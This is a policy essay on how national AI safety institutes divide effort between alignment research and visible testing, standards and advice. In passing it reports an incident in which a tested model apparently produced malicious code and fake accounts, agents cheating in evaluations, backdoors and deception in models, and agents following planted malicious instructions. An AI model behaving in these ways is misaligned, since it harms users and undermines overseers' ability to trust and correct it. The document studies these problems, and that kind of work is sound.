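Four months after the incident, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that help build their successors. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read that passage to a committee of MPs the next day. His office then published the four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

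On alignment, the directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that the techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

The directors told Burnham, the most powerful person they answer to, that the field did not yet have a reliable answer to the main problem, and they included the part their own institute works in. They could have sent him a list of models tested and weaknesses fixed, so their choice suggests that they care about more than visible achievements. A prime minister who has heard this will find it harder to believe that more testing is enough.

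The letter is weaker evidence about what the institute does with its money. Writing four pages takes little time, and an agency could send such a warning while moving its alignment researchers to other work. The letter also helped the institute. Burnham told MPs that the institute was a "global asset", offered its expertise to other countries and gave it a part in his plans for the G20. This is consistent with Niskanen's view that agencies promote demand for their own services.

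That suspicion has limits too. The Treasury had announced the extra £120 million five weeks before the letter, so the directors did not need the warning to obtain that money. Burnham had also been collecting views on AI from companies and other leaders for weeks, and his office may have wanted something in writing. A warning can still be correct even if it makes an institute more important.

### Conviction or reputation

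The grants, the investigation and the letter are all evidence that the institute has not simply given up hard research for easy publicity. The grants and the investigation are better evidence of its priorities because the institute gave up more for them. The grants used money that could have paid for tests, while the investigation took the time of scarce researchers and kept attention on an embarrassing episode. The letter required almost nothing.

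All three could also have served the institute's reputation. Alignment grants win the respect of scientists, whom it needs as recruits and advisers. The incident report limited the damage from an event that would probably have come out anyway, since the software maintainer had seen the malicious code and the fake accounts. The later investigation directed attention to the model's conduct and away from the institute's decision to leave the internet connected. But the institute did not use the model's conduct to excuse that decision, and acknowledged that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave.

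A researcher with a grant to study deceptive models can do the work whether the institute's leaders are sincere or want to impress other scientists, as Carpenter's theory would predict. The leaders' motives start to matter when good research would not improve the institute's standing, or would harm it.

How the institute handles failed grants would be one such test. Many alignment projects will probably produce nothing that anyone outside the field notices. An institute committed to the research will publish what went wrong and renew some of the grants whose failures were informative, while one that mainly wants admiration will let those grants lapse and move the money to teams with prominent results.

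A damaging discovery that only the institute knew about would reveal more about why it is open. Suppose its researchers found that its cyber tests, which ministers quote in Parliament, poorly predicted what models can do in real attacks. Nobody else would have the data, so the staff could quietly replace the tests. If they published the finding, reputation would be a much less convincing explanation, though they might still hope to earn the trust of other specialists. The July incident couldn't provide this evidence because people outside the institute already knew that something had happened.

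These observations would help to reveal the leaders' motives, but even a sincere director can run out of researchers. To detect whether other work is displacing alignment research, an outsider would want to know how the institute divides the £120 million and what its alignment staff do while it prepares standards for the G20. The published record offers a rough check on what the staff do. If the researchers who wrote the April and October reports spend 2027 on standards and publish no new alignment work, the standards have probably displaced it. If the institute hires other people for the standards and keeps publishing alignment papers, the standards will have done little harm to alignment research.

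## How the US institute and smaller institutes adapt to survive

The UK institute has kept the support of three prime ministers, but the US institute had to win over a new administration that disliked its original purpose. It had no law to protect it and no assured budget beyond the current year. A director who fears closure has to offer something the next government already wants, and can't refuse an awkward task and wait for a better one, as a director seeking growth could.

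### The risk of closure

Downs thought agencies rarely die, and the political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm it in 1976. He found that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still operating 50 years later. But his comparison missed any agency that opened and closed between those dates. In 2002 the political scientist David Lewis found that 62 per cent of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed. He mainly blamed political turnover, because agencies were most at risk when their opponents came to power.

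An agency with an uncertain future has reason to avoid long research projects, even if its director cares only about long research. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. It then has an 89 per cent chance of surviving long enough to finish a six-month test (0.8 to the power of 0.5), but a 33 per cent chance for a five-year research programme (0.8⁵). If the yearly chance of survival rises to 98 per cent, the five-year programme's chance rises to 90 per cent. A government can therefore discourage hard research just by leaving an institute's future uncertain, even if nobody rewards short or visible projects, which makes this problem separate from the multitask problem.

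### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. FedScoop reports that Congress never formally authorised it. Most later changes also came from the executive branch.

| Date | Change | Who decided |
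|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Creation as the AI Safety Institute | Biden administration |
| Early 2025 | Threat of mass dismissals at NIST | Trump administration |
| June 2025 | New name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a new task list | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| January 2026 | Up to $10 million for the year | Congress |
| April 2026 | Removal of a director after four days | White House |
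| May 2026 | Testing agreements with three more companies | The institute, following Lutnick's directives |
| June 2026 | A halt to public reports on models | Trump administration |
| Autumn 2026 | "Super Intelligence" name; plans for senior staff to report to the White House | White House |

The US institute began moving towards national security before Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2024 a Biden memorandum made it the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. A month later it started a task force with defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

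Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the press reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss almost 500 recent hires. Federal agencies can dismiss employees fairly easily in their first year or two, and nearly everyone at the institute was new. The eventual cuts were smaller, and the institute stayed open.

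When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he dropped "safety" from the name but kept the central idea of the Biden memorandum. The institute is still "industry's primary point of contact" for testing, according to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It evaluates models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and it looks for hidden dangers in US adversaries' AI systems. It also represents US interests abroad, partly to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology.

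In March 2026 the institute's chief of staff presented five areas of work: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list did not include alignment. Opponents could have dismissed the original institute as a leftover from the Biden years, but that is hard to do now that it helps American companies and monitors Chinese ones.

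The public record doesn't show how much of this adaptation came from the staff. Lutnick announced the new tasks, but officials who had spent the spring expecting to be dismissed may well have suggested work he would like.

### Chinese models and American companies

The institute's reports on Chinese models fit the administration's priorities especially well. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June.

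A test that finds a rival's product insecure is easy to explain to a politician. It is also useful to a company that installs one of these models on its own systems and needs to know whether an attacker can take control of the model. The models are open-weight, so the institute can test them without their developers' cooperation.

The US institute needs goodwill to see unreleased American models. It signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the change as a sharp turn from the administration's earlier stance. NIST said the new agreements built on partnerships that it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations,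 according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Those figures suggest that the US institute is productive, but its tests have had limited influence. In 2026 the government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute had little involvement in either decision, though it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline. The companies' published safety reports on these models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found, but none that the US institute found. The US institute may have found fewer, or may have shared its findings privately.

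The US institute has made itself useful inside the government in less visible ways. NIST lists an agreement under which the institute helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal offices use it. The agency would have to replace that help if the institute closed, so it has a practical reason to want the institute to survive.

### Who controls the results

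The institute had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July. The head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, then became acting director while continuing to run NIST.

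In June an executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. The US institute had treated hacking as one of its main subjects but was not among the agencies in charge, so it lost part of its role. This fits Downs's theory well, because stronger agencies moved into a field where responsibilities were still unclear.

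Officials also told the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume in a letter to two White House officials rather than to Lutnick (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This suggests he thought the White House would make the decision. His main example of valuable work was the research on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so the institute's reports on China had given it a supporter in Congress.

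The halt was partial. The institute's website carries its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two weeks after the executive order. Since its latest name change, the institute has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a difficult or dangerous task. So it can still publish methods, and apparently some findings about Chinese models. But outsiders now lack its findings about American models, which matter most for judging whether the leading systems are safe.

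A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for October's plan to have senior staff report to the White House, according to Reuters. Critics fear that the administration could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while supporters of the move hope for more influence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. The institute may be giving up autonomy to survive, unlike Wilson's agencies, which gave up money to keep theirs. However, the institute's staff had little say.

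### What remains of hard research in the US institute

Several facts suggest that hard research continues at the institute, although its list of five priorities makes it look as if that work has ended. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety when Transformer examined it in mid-2026. Two people familiar with the institute said that testing and research were continuing. The institute's research blog has covered how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a problem closely related to models behaving differently when tested.

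Some difficult questions also fit under the new headings. The institute has to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave only when it meets a certain trigger. Ordinary tests don't bring out this behaviour, and methods that do could also help to reveal a model that deceives its own developer. A scientist at the institute could therefore study a hard alignment problem and accurately describe it as work on China, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

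The phrase "demonstrable risks" is a more serious limit. Much alignment research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can demonstrate their dangers. A manager who applied the phrase strictly would reject that research, however good it was.

A benchmark published in October shows how the institute can work with little money of its own. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, developed DualChem with the institute under an agreement from February 2025. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses. Experts wrote the questions to avoid openly dangerous requests, because earlier tests had concentrated on those. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*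 (2026).

The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. This result is more interesting than a score for chemical knowledge because it separates a model's ability to identify danger from its tendency to refuse.

Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject, so DualChem reflects officials' priorities more than the company's. One weakness of the partnership is that Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Scale hopes to build similar tests for other subjects. If the institute relies on such partners, it needs enough experts of its own to notice when a test favours a particular company's product.

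### Money and a place in law

Congress allotted the institute "up to" $10 million for 2026, so it could receive less. The spending agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, gave NIST $1.85 billion, so the institute could receive at most about half of 1 per cent of NIST's budget. Transformer puts the institute's total funding for the year at $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. A loan is a poor basis for a long research programme. The UK institute had a larger budget and more than three times as many staff.

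Legislators from both parties want to make the institute more secure. Four senators introduced a bill to put it into law in February 2026, and an earlier version had cleared a committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which a committee backed in June, would authorise $20 million a year and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reports.

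The bill would make the institute harder to close, but not permanent. It would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and the law would expire after five years. The director could publish evaluations and send advice straight to the National Security Council, but would have no power to regulate. Information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it.

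The bill's duties mostly concern security and misuse. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, appears once, in a list of subjects for voluntary standards. The bill would also let the director do anything else needed to measure AI risks, so it would permit alignment research without requiring any. In mid-September Congress was still debating AI regulation, with no vote expected soon, according to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026).

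### The EU AI Office and the duties of a regulator

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The EU's AI Act gives the office duties that a hostile politician can't remove by renaming it. The law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but many were lawyers and policy specialists, and only some of the staff worked on advanced models.

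Under the code of practice that accompanies the law, developers must consider four risks: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control of an AI system. The last gives the office a standing reason to care about deception and evasion of oversight, which the American priorities leave out. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for outside technical help with evaluating models, with part of it set aside for loss of control.

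However, the law does more to keep the office's work going than to keep it focused on hard research, because a regulator has reasons to prefer measurable work. If the office fines a company, the company can challenge the decision in court, where judges will ask whether the test was sound. A standard hacking exercise would hold up better than an experimental test for deception that specialists still dispute. The office might study deception for years and still base its first cases on missing documents. Enforcement also makes companies less likely to volunteer information that the office could use against them.

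### Five smaller institutes

Most of the smaller national institutes are part of an older organisation, which keeps their costs low and gives them staff from the start. The table uses figures that governments announced around the time each institute opened. These figures cover different things; Singapore's, for example, is for a whole research centre.

| Country | Host | Announced resources | Main work |
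|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A government agency that promotes information technology | A small staff, some on loan from other bodies | Guides for testing, incidents and business use |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre in 2022 | University research, joint tests |
| South Korea | A state electronics research institute | About 30 planned staff | Risk assessment, testing methods |
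| Canada | The industry ministry, with two research bodies | C$50 million over five years | Research grants and government projects |
| India | A network of universities and other institutions | 204.6 million rupees for safe and trusted AI over five years | Projects on deepfakes, bias and related subjects |

Canada's budget is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million. That is not far below the $10 million Congress allowed for the US institute, even though several of the companies with the most advanced models are American. India's budget is about $2.4 million over five years, or 0.2 per cent of its national AI programme. If one researcher costs $400,000 a year, including salary, overheads and computing, Canada could pay for fewer than 20 and India for one.

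All five do some original work, but not all of them do hard research, meaning alignment or tests that have no agreed method. The research bodies in Canada's programme give grants to scientists, and Canada joined the UK-led Alignment Project as a funder. This lets a small institute support difficult research without hiring specialists in every part of the field. Singapore's institute is part of a university, where failed experiments are less embarrassing than in a ministry.

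Japan's institute concentrates on advice. Its incident-response framework is meant to help organisations limit damage and keep running when AI fails. The institute hopes this will help make AI "a controllable business asset". A hospital or factory could use such a document immediately, but would get little help from a paper on deceptive models. The work suits an agency that already serves businesses. The institute was never equipped to do alignment research, so it would be unfair to call this work a retreat from it.

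South Korea has gone furthest in protecting its institute by law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lists a safety institute among the bodies the science minister may operate. The minister can decide its size, but a later minister can't justify ending its work by saying it has no legal basis.

### Joint tests and a new name

The national institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the EU and Kenya. By the end of 2025 the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is easier to support for a government that thinks of safety as a cover for regulation. It also describes the members' main shared work, a series of exercises in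 which they tested the same models and compared results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, multilingual skills and its tendency to invent facts that weren't in a text. Small differences in method affected the scores. For instance, if two teams give a model different instructions or let its answers vary by different amounts, they may report different abilities for the same system. A government comparing two national reports could wrongly conclude that the models differ when only the testing methods do.

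The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated thousands of prompts and asked two models for help with things such as crime and privacy breaches. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The teams used AI to grade the answers but found that people still needed to check the grades, because an automated grader could miss a partial refusal or a warning followed by harmful advice.

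The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents in July 2025. One group tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, and another tested the agents' hacking skills. Testers had to examine the steps an agent took as well as the final outcome, because an agent that fails to carry out a fraud may have refused, or may have tried and clicked the wrong button. Testers who looked only at the outcome would record both as safe.

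The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST also lists on its website. The exercises addressed a real scientific problem, because nobody can tell whether models are becoming safer if each institute measures something slightly different. Making tests comparable is still a smaller achievement than building a reliable test for deception, and agreeing on a weak test carries the same risk here as at the ITU.

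Language testing also suits smaller institutes particularly well. A Singaporean or Kenyan team may notice a harmful answer that a British researcher working from a translation would miss. The models in the first two exercises were open-weight, so the smaller members could take part without the early access that companies gave to Britain and the United States.

### Whether means or visibility explains their choices

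Lack of money explains much of why smaller institutes widen their work. An institute with a dozen specialists can't test every new model for hacking and biological risks while also running long alignment experiments. Standards and joint exercises let it use work from larger institutes and keep it in contact with researchers it couldn't afford to hire.

But institutes with small budgets can still do some hard research. A university team could afford to repeat Chen and colleagues' experiments on deception, for instance, because the experiments used small models. Canada's government has limited money but has reserved some of it, through grants, for difficult questions.

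The US institute, by contrast, has had well-known alignment specialists and access to unreleased models, which most smaller institutes lack, yet its stated priorities omit alignment. The wishes of the White House and the Commerce Secretary explain this better than its small budget does, because a body with 20 researchers could still assign two of them to alignment.

Among the smaller institutes, the host organisation seems to influence the work more than visibility does. The Japanese institute developed within an agency that advises businesses, and it writes advice for businesses. Singapore's grew out of a university centre and does research. Wilson's idea that staff do what they see as their real job would predict this pattern, but five countries are too few to confirm it. Governments also probably chose hosts that suited the work they already wanted.

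To show that visibility matters in its own right, we would need to see a small institute choose a showy project over a difficult one it could afford. Japan's institute would be a good test if it received enough money to hire 20 more researchers. If it used them for more guidebooks and conferences without being told to, a lack of resources would no longer be a convincing explanation for that choice.

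## Broad or narrow mandates, and rules that could protect hard research

A government that wants its AI institute to do hard research can give it a narrow mandate, so that little else competes for the researchers' time. Or it can give the institute a broader mandate, with rules that protect the research. A narrow mandate is simpler, but it leaves some harms to other bodies, which may lack the money or specialists to deal with them.

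### The case for a broad mandate

Ministers took bias out of the UK institute's work in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle left bias to other schemes in his department, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge (statement in Parallel Parliament, 2025), but Burnham has since abolished the department.

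Witnesses later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without good reason. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but nobody coordinates the regulators' work, so some victims cannot get redress, according to the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The regulators also started with far less money for AI than the institute. By September 2024 the government had set aside £10 million to build up their AI skills and £400 million for the institute to the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. Bias was therefore left to bodies with fewer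 AI specialists than the institute had.

Poorer countries have a similar complaint. An institute that exists only to protect its own citizens from attack has little reason to look for the weaker safeguards that the joint tests found in languages other than English. Companies probably also gain less from fixing a failure in Kiswahili than one in English.

Some of this neglected work is also difficult, so a broad mandate can add hard problems as well as easy ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that laboratory tests provide only part of the evidence needed to assess a model, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. For example, to find out whether a system that scores prisoners is fair, testers would have to study how prison staff use the scores, and specialists have no agreed way to do that.

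Supporters of breadth also argue that visible work supports less visible research. A minister told Parliament that close cooperation with AI companies had let the UK institute test more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A company that got useful results from one test has a reason to share its next model, which alignment researchers can then study too. This argument is sound for testing but much weaker for summits, guidebooks and advice to small farmers, which don't give anyone access to unreleased models.

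An institute that gains access through goodwill may also lose some of its independence. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear unsafe systems for military use. Khlaaf (2025) wanted evaluation kept independent of industry partnerships. An institute that followed this advice would publish more freely but might see fewer models before release.

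### The case for a narrow mandate

The most detailed plan for a narrow mandate is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from about mid-2025. It proposes enlarging the US institute into a centre "focused on large-scale AI risks", with separate divisions for evaluation, emergencies and research. Staff would test models for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception or power-seeking, and carry out and fund research on alignment and control. The director could warn the President directly. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up. Running it would cost $67–155 million a year, roughly seven to 15 times the institute's present $10 million.

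Few other bodies could do this work. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Other tests use secrets such as nuclear weapon designs. The memo therefore calls for a computing facility cut off from outside networks and secure against attacks by foreign states. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Many universities could get enough chips, but hardly any could guard them against a foreign intelligence service. A university or an equality regulator could, however, audit a hiring tool if somebody paid for it.

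The shortage of experts is a weaker argument for narrow mandates than it seems, because the people who audit hiring tools are often statisticians and social scientists, and few of them would otherwise be designing tests for deception. A broad institute could hire both kinds of specialist. But they would compete for the director's attention and for a budget that may not grow, so a broad mandate would have some drawbacks even if nobody changed jobs.

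A narrow mandate also makes it easier to hold an institute to account. When the UK government renamed its institute, it promised that the focus would be "clearer than ever", and economists' work on vague missions suggests that a clearer focus should strengthen the staff's incentives. But specifying an institute's subjects doesn't guarantee that it will do difficult work. An institute with a security-only mandate could repeat the same hacking tests every year without leaving its remit. The US institute's published priorities are fairly narrow and omit alignment.

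Much of the disagreement is about who would do the work that a narrow institute gave up. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee called for a new oversight body with strong powers over the whole AI supply chain, so it did not need the UK institute to do this work. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute similarly would accept a law limited to the most advanced AI only if ministers also gave existing regulators more money and a plan for filling the gaps. It also warns against defining the UK institute's role purely in terms of national security.

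This seems the best answer to the dispute, provided that governments both narrow the institute's work and fund the regulators. Large-scale risks need an institute with rare skills and secure facilities, while discrimination needs regulators who know prisons or employment law and can order someone to stop. If ministers narrow the institute but leave the regulators short of money, people whom AI has already harmed will be worse off.

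### Critics who want these bodies to be small

Other critics object to the size and power of such bodies on grounds of economic freedom, whatever subjects the bodies cover. They argue that an institute starts by offering free tests, the tests become standards, and eventually no company dares to release a model without approval. The American government's delay of GPT-5.6 gives them an example. A large company can wait and pay lawyers, but a start-up may run out of money. According to Niskanen's theory, ministers who can't judge an agency's costs also tend to buy too much from it.

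Large companies may also learn to use the institute against their rivals. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a growing risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms gain control of the rules meant for them. It also thought the government viewed AI safety too narrowly and should give more weight to AI's opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Burges Salmon reports that the peers wanted better governance and transparency at the institute, a milder remedy than shrinking it.

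These concerns apply much more to standards, certificates and enforcement than to research, because a paper on deceptive models doesn't restrict what companies can sell. Someone who distrusts regulation could still want the state to pay for alignment research, since a company has less reason to fund findings that its competitors can copy. An institute designed this way might be small and spend most of its money on hard research. The danger is that politicians who want a smaller state will cut long projects that have no results yet, because those are easy to cut.

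### What happened when the IMF widened its scope

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies. It traditionally concentrated on exchange rates, central banking, public finances and the financial sector. Between 2018 and 2022, its Executive Board, which represents the member states, approved strategies for five newer subjects: governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) that this expansion was lawful and that members broadly agreed the new subjects mattered, so the charge of mission creep is largely unfounded.

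The new work still strained the organisation, because its budget stayed mostly flat after inflation. Managers shifted priorities and found savings, staff worked under heavy pressure, and the quality and depth of the work became uneven in both old and new subjects. The Board approved a one-off increase in 2021, but it was smaller than management had first requested. Before October 2026, the UK institute was in a similar position, with ministers adding tasks while its budget stayed roughly level.

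The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also explains why the scope kept growing. The Fund's tests for taking on a subject set a "relatively low hurdle", and it never decided that any of the newer subjects had stopped being relevant. The Managing Director regularly published a policy agenda, and the evaluators thought that avoiding repetition gave a reason to raise new subjects each time. The Fund announced some strategies before their funding was agreed, and staff later had to scale them down. Most of the Board's directors thought the Managing Director and a few powerful members had driven the choices. By 2024 the Fund had also begun working on AI.

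The evaluators couldn't say how much staff time the traditional work had lost, because the Fund's time-recording system didn't show which subjects staff worked on. So the review is good evidence that a wider scope on a flat budget overloads people, but only indirect evidence that new work displaces old work. The IMF's older work also had protection that alignment research lacks, since the Fund covers its core subjects in depth every year and has long employed specialists in them.

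The evaluators suggested that, for some new subjects, the Fund could point out a problem and leave the detailed work to an organisation that knows more about it. This approach would also suit an AI institute. If it noticed bias while testing a model, it could report it to a regulator without starting a bias programme. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2024), the Managing Director agreed that the Fund had to consider its scope, resources and risks together.

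### When targets harm the work

In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig examines when tight control from headquarters harms aid projects. Politicians want proof that aid works, so managers set targets that staff can count. Field staff then concentrate on the targets and have less freedom to act on things they know but can't prove, such as which official is about to lose his job. But staff with more freedom can make mistakes or pursue their own interests. Honig expected the damage from tight control to be greatest where conditions change quickly.

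For an article that shares the book's approach, Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, collected ratings of more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Each project had a score from 1 to 6. Honig gave each agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1, based on surveys of how secure its political support was and how willing it was to give up control. A published index of state fragility stood in for unpredictability. In simplified form, the model is

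Success = β₁U + β₂(U × A) + controls + fixed effects

U is the unpredictability of the country and A is the autonomy of the agency. The effect of each extra unit of unpredictability is β₁ + β₂A. If β₁ is negative and β₂ is positive, projects do worse in unpredictable countries, but the decline is smaller for agencies with more autonomy. The fixed effects remove constant differences between agencies, including any tendency to rate their own projects generously.

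The results fitted this prediction. Honig compared a fairly stable country, such as Armenia in 2014, with a fragile one, such as Nigeria. The predicted score was more than half a point lower in the fragile country for the least autonomous agency, but only about 0.06 points lower for the most autonomous. The pattern held when Honig accounted for who had rated the project, and the more autonomous agencies did not seem to be picking easier places to work.

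Honig studied only nine agencies, and his autonomy scores don't change over time. The freer agencies might also have been better at working in fragile countries for some other reason, such as more experienced staff. His method can't show that one agency's projects were better than another's, because each agency may have had its own standard for a good score.

He made that comparison using case studies. In South Africa in the mid-2000s, the American agency USAID and Britain's aid department, DFID, both tried to improve local government. USAID sent trainers and counted the people who attended their sessions. It met its targets, but little changed in the municipalities, and one person involved described the measure as counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set their own goals. They had some success, and the national government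 later used the project as a model for its own programme.

The link to AI research is an analogy, but one of Honig's later findings makes it closer. In *The Power of Letting Go*, Honig (2019) reports from a larger set of projects that autonomy helped mainly with work that is hard to measure, such as improving how a country manages its transport, and not with road building. Routine hacking tests are like road building, since a target of 20 tests a year may do little harm. An alignment researcher is more like the resident adviser, who has to notice that a plan is failing and change it. In a brief for the Center for Global Development, Honig adds that data on such work are too poor to be the sole basis for rewarding or punishing staff.

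Political insecurity made the problem worse. USAID had one of the lowest autonomy scores of the 33 agencies Honig could rate, and a senior official described it as "under siege" from Congress. Honig found that such agencies rely more on numbers because they need something to show. The American AI institute is insecure in the same way, so it may find it hardest to give its researchers the freedom they need. A reviewer for Oxfam regretted that the book has so little on how such agencies could improve their situation.

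### A legal basis and reserved money

Establishing an institute by statute would mainly reduce the fear of closure, which discourages long projects. The Tony Blair Institute paper proposed making the UK institute a separate technical body by law, with "operational freedom and limited political control". It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body that lost effectiveness because governments never gave it the independence it was supposed to have.

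An independent institute might lose the Prime Minister's attention. Legislators also tend to write their current worries into law, so an institute might have to keep testing for risks that no longer matter. To avoid this, the paper proposes leaving technical details out of the law. But a statute that doesn't mention alignment protects only the institute, and its director could still move every alignment researcher to testing.

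Ring-fenced money, which the director can spend only on research, deals with that problem directly. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends funding over several years with its own line in the federal budget. The earlier model gives a rough idea of the cost. When testing and research compete (γ = 0.5) and ministers add a reward of 1 for testing, the institute does 2 units of testing and no research. Suppose a rule holds research at 0.67 units, its level before the reward. The best amount of testing is then

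t₁ = 1 + α − γt₂ = 2 − 0.33 = 1.67

Ministers get a sixth less testing than they otherwise would, but still two and a half times as much as before the reward.

This works only if the rule covers people's time as well as money, and defines research carefully. Under the memo, 40 to 60 per cent of the new centre's staff would do "technical research", which includes evaluations as well as alignment and interpretability. A director could therefore fill the whole category with people running standard tests. But too strict a definition would also do harm. In the summer of 2026, the British alignment team dropped its plans so that it could study Mythos 5's attacks, and a rule that tied its money to those plans might have prevented some of its best work.

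### Grants, staff figures and outside review

Grants to outside researchers, such as those from the UK's Alignment Project, protect some of the work because an institute's director can't pull a university team off its experiment when a G20 deadline is near. But the team will usually lack access to unreleased models and can't do work that needs a secure government facility, so grants are best suited to theory and to experiments on small or open-weight models. Universities also have their own measurable targets, especially publications, so researchers may still be pressed for quick results, by a head of department rather than a minister.

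Publishing how many people work on each area would cost less than any of these measures. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office recommended that the Fund track its budget by policy area, and the Tony Blair Institute, in its paper, asked the UK institute to publish how it allocates its resources. A yearly table could show the staff-years spent on alignment, new kinds of test, routine tests, standards and advice to ministers. If alignment fell from 20 staff-years to 12 while standards rose from two to ten, outside scientists could ask why, and the director would expect that question before making the change.

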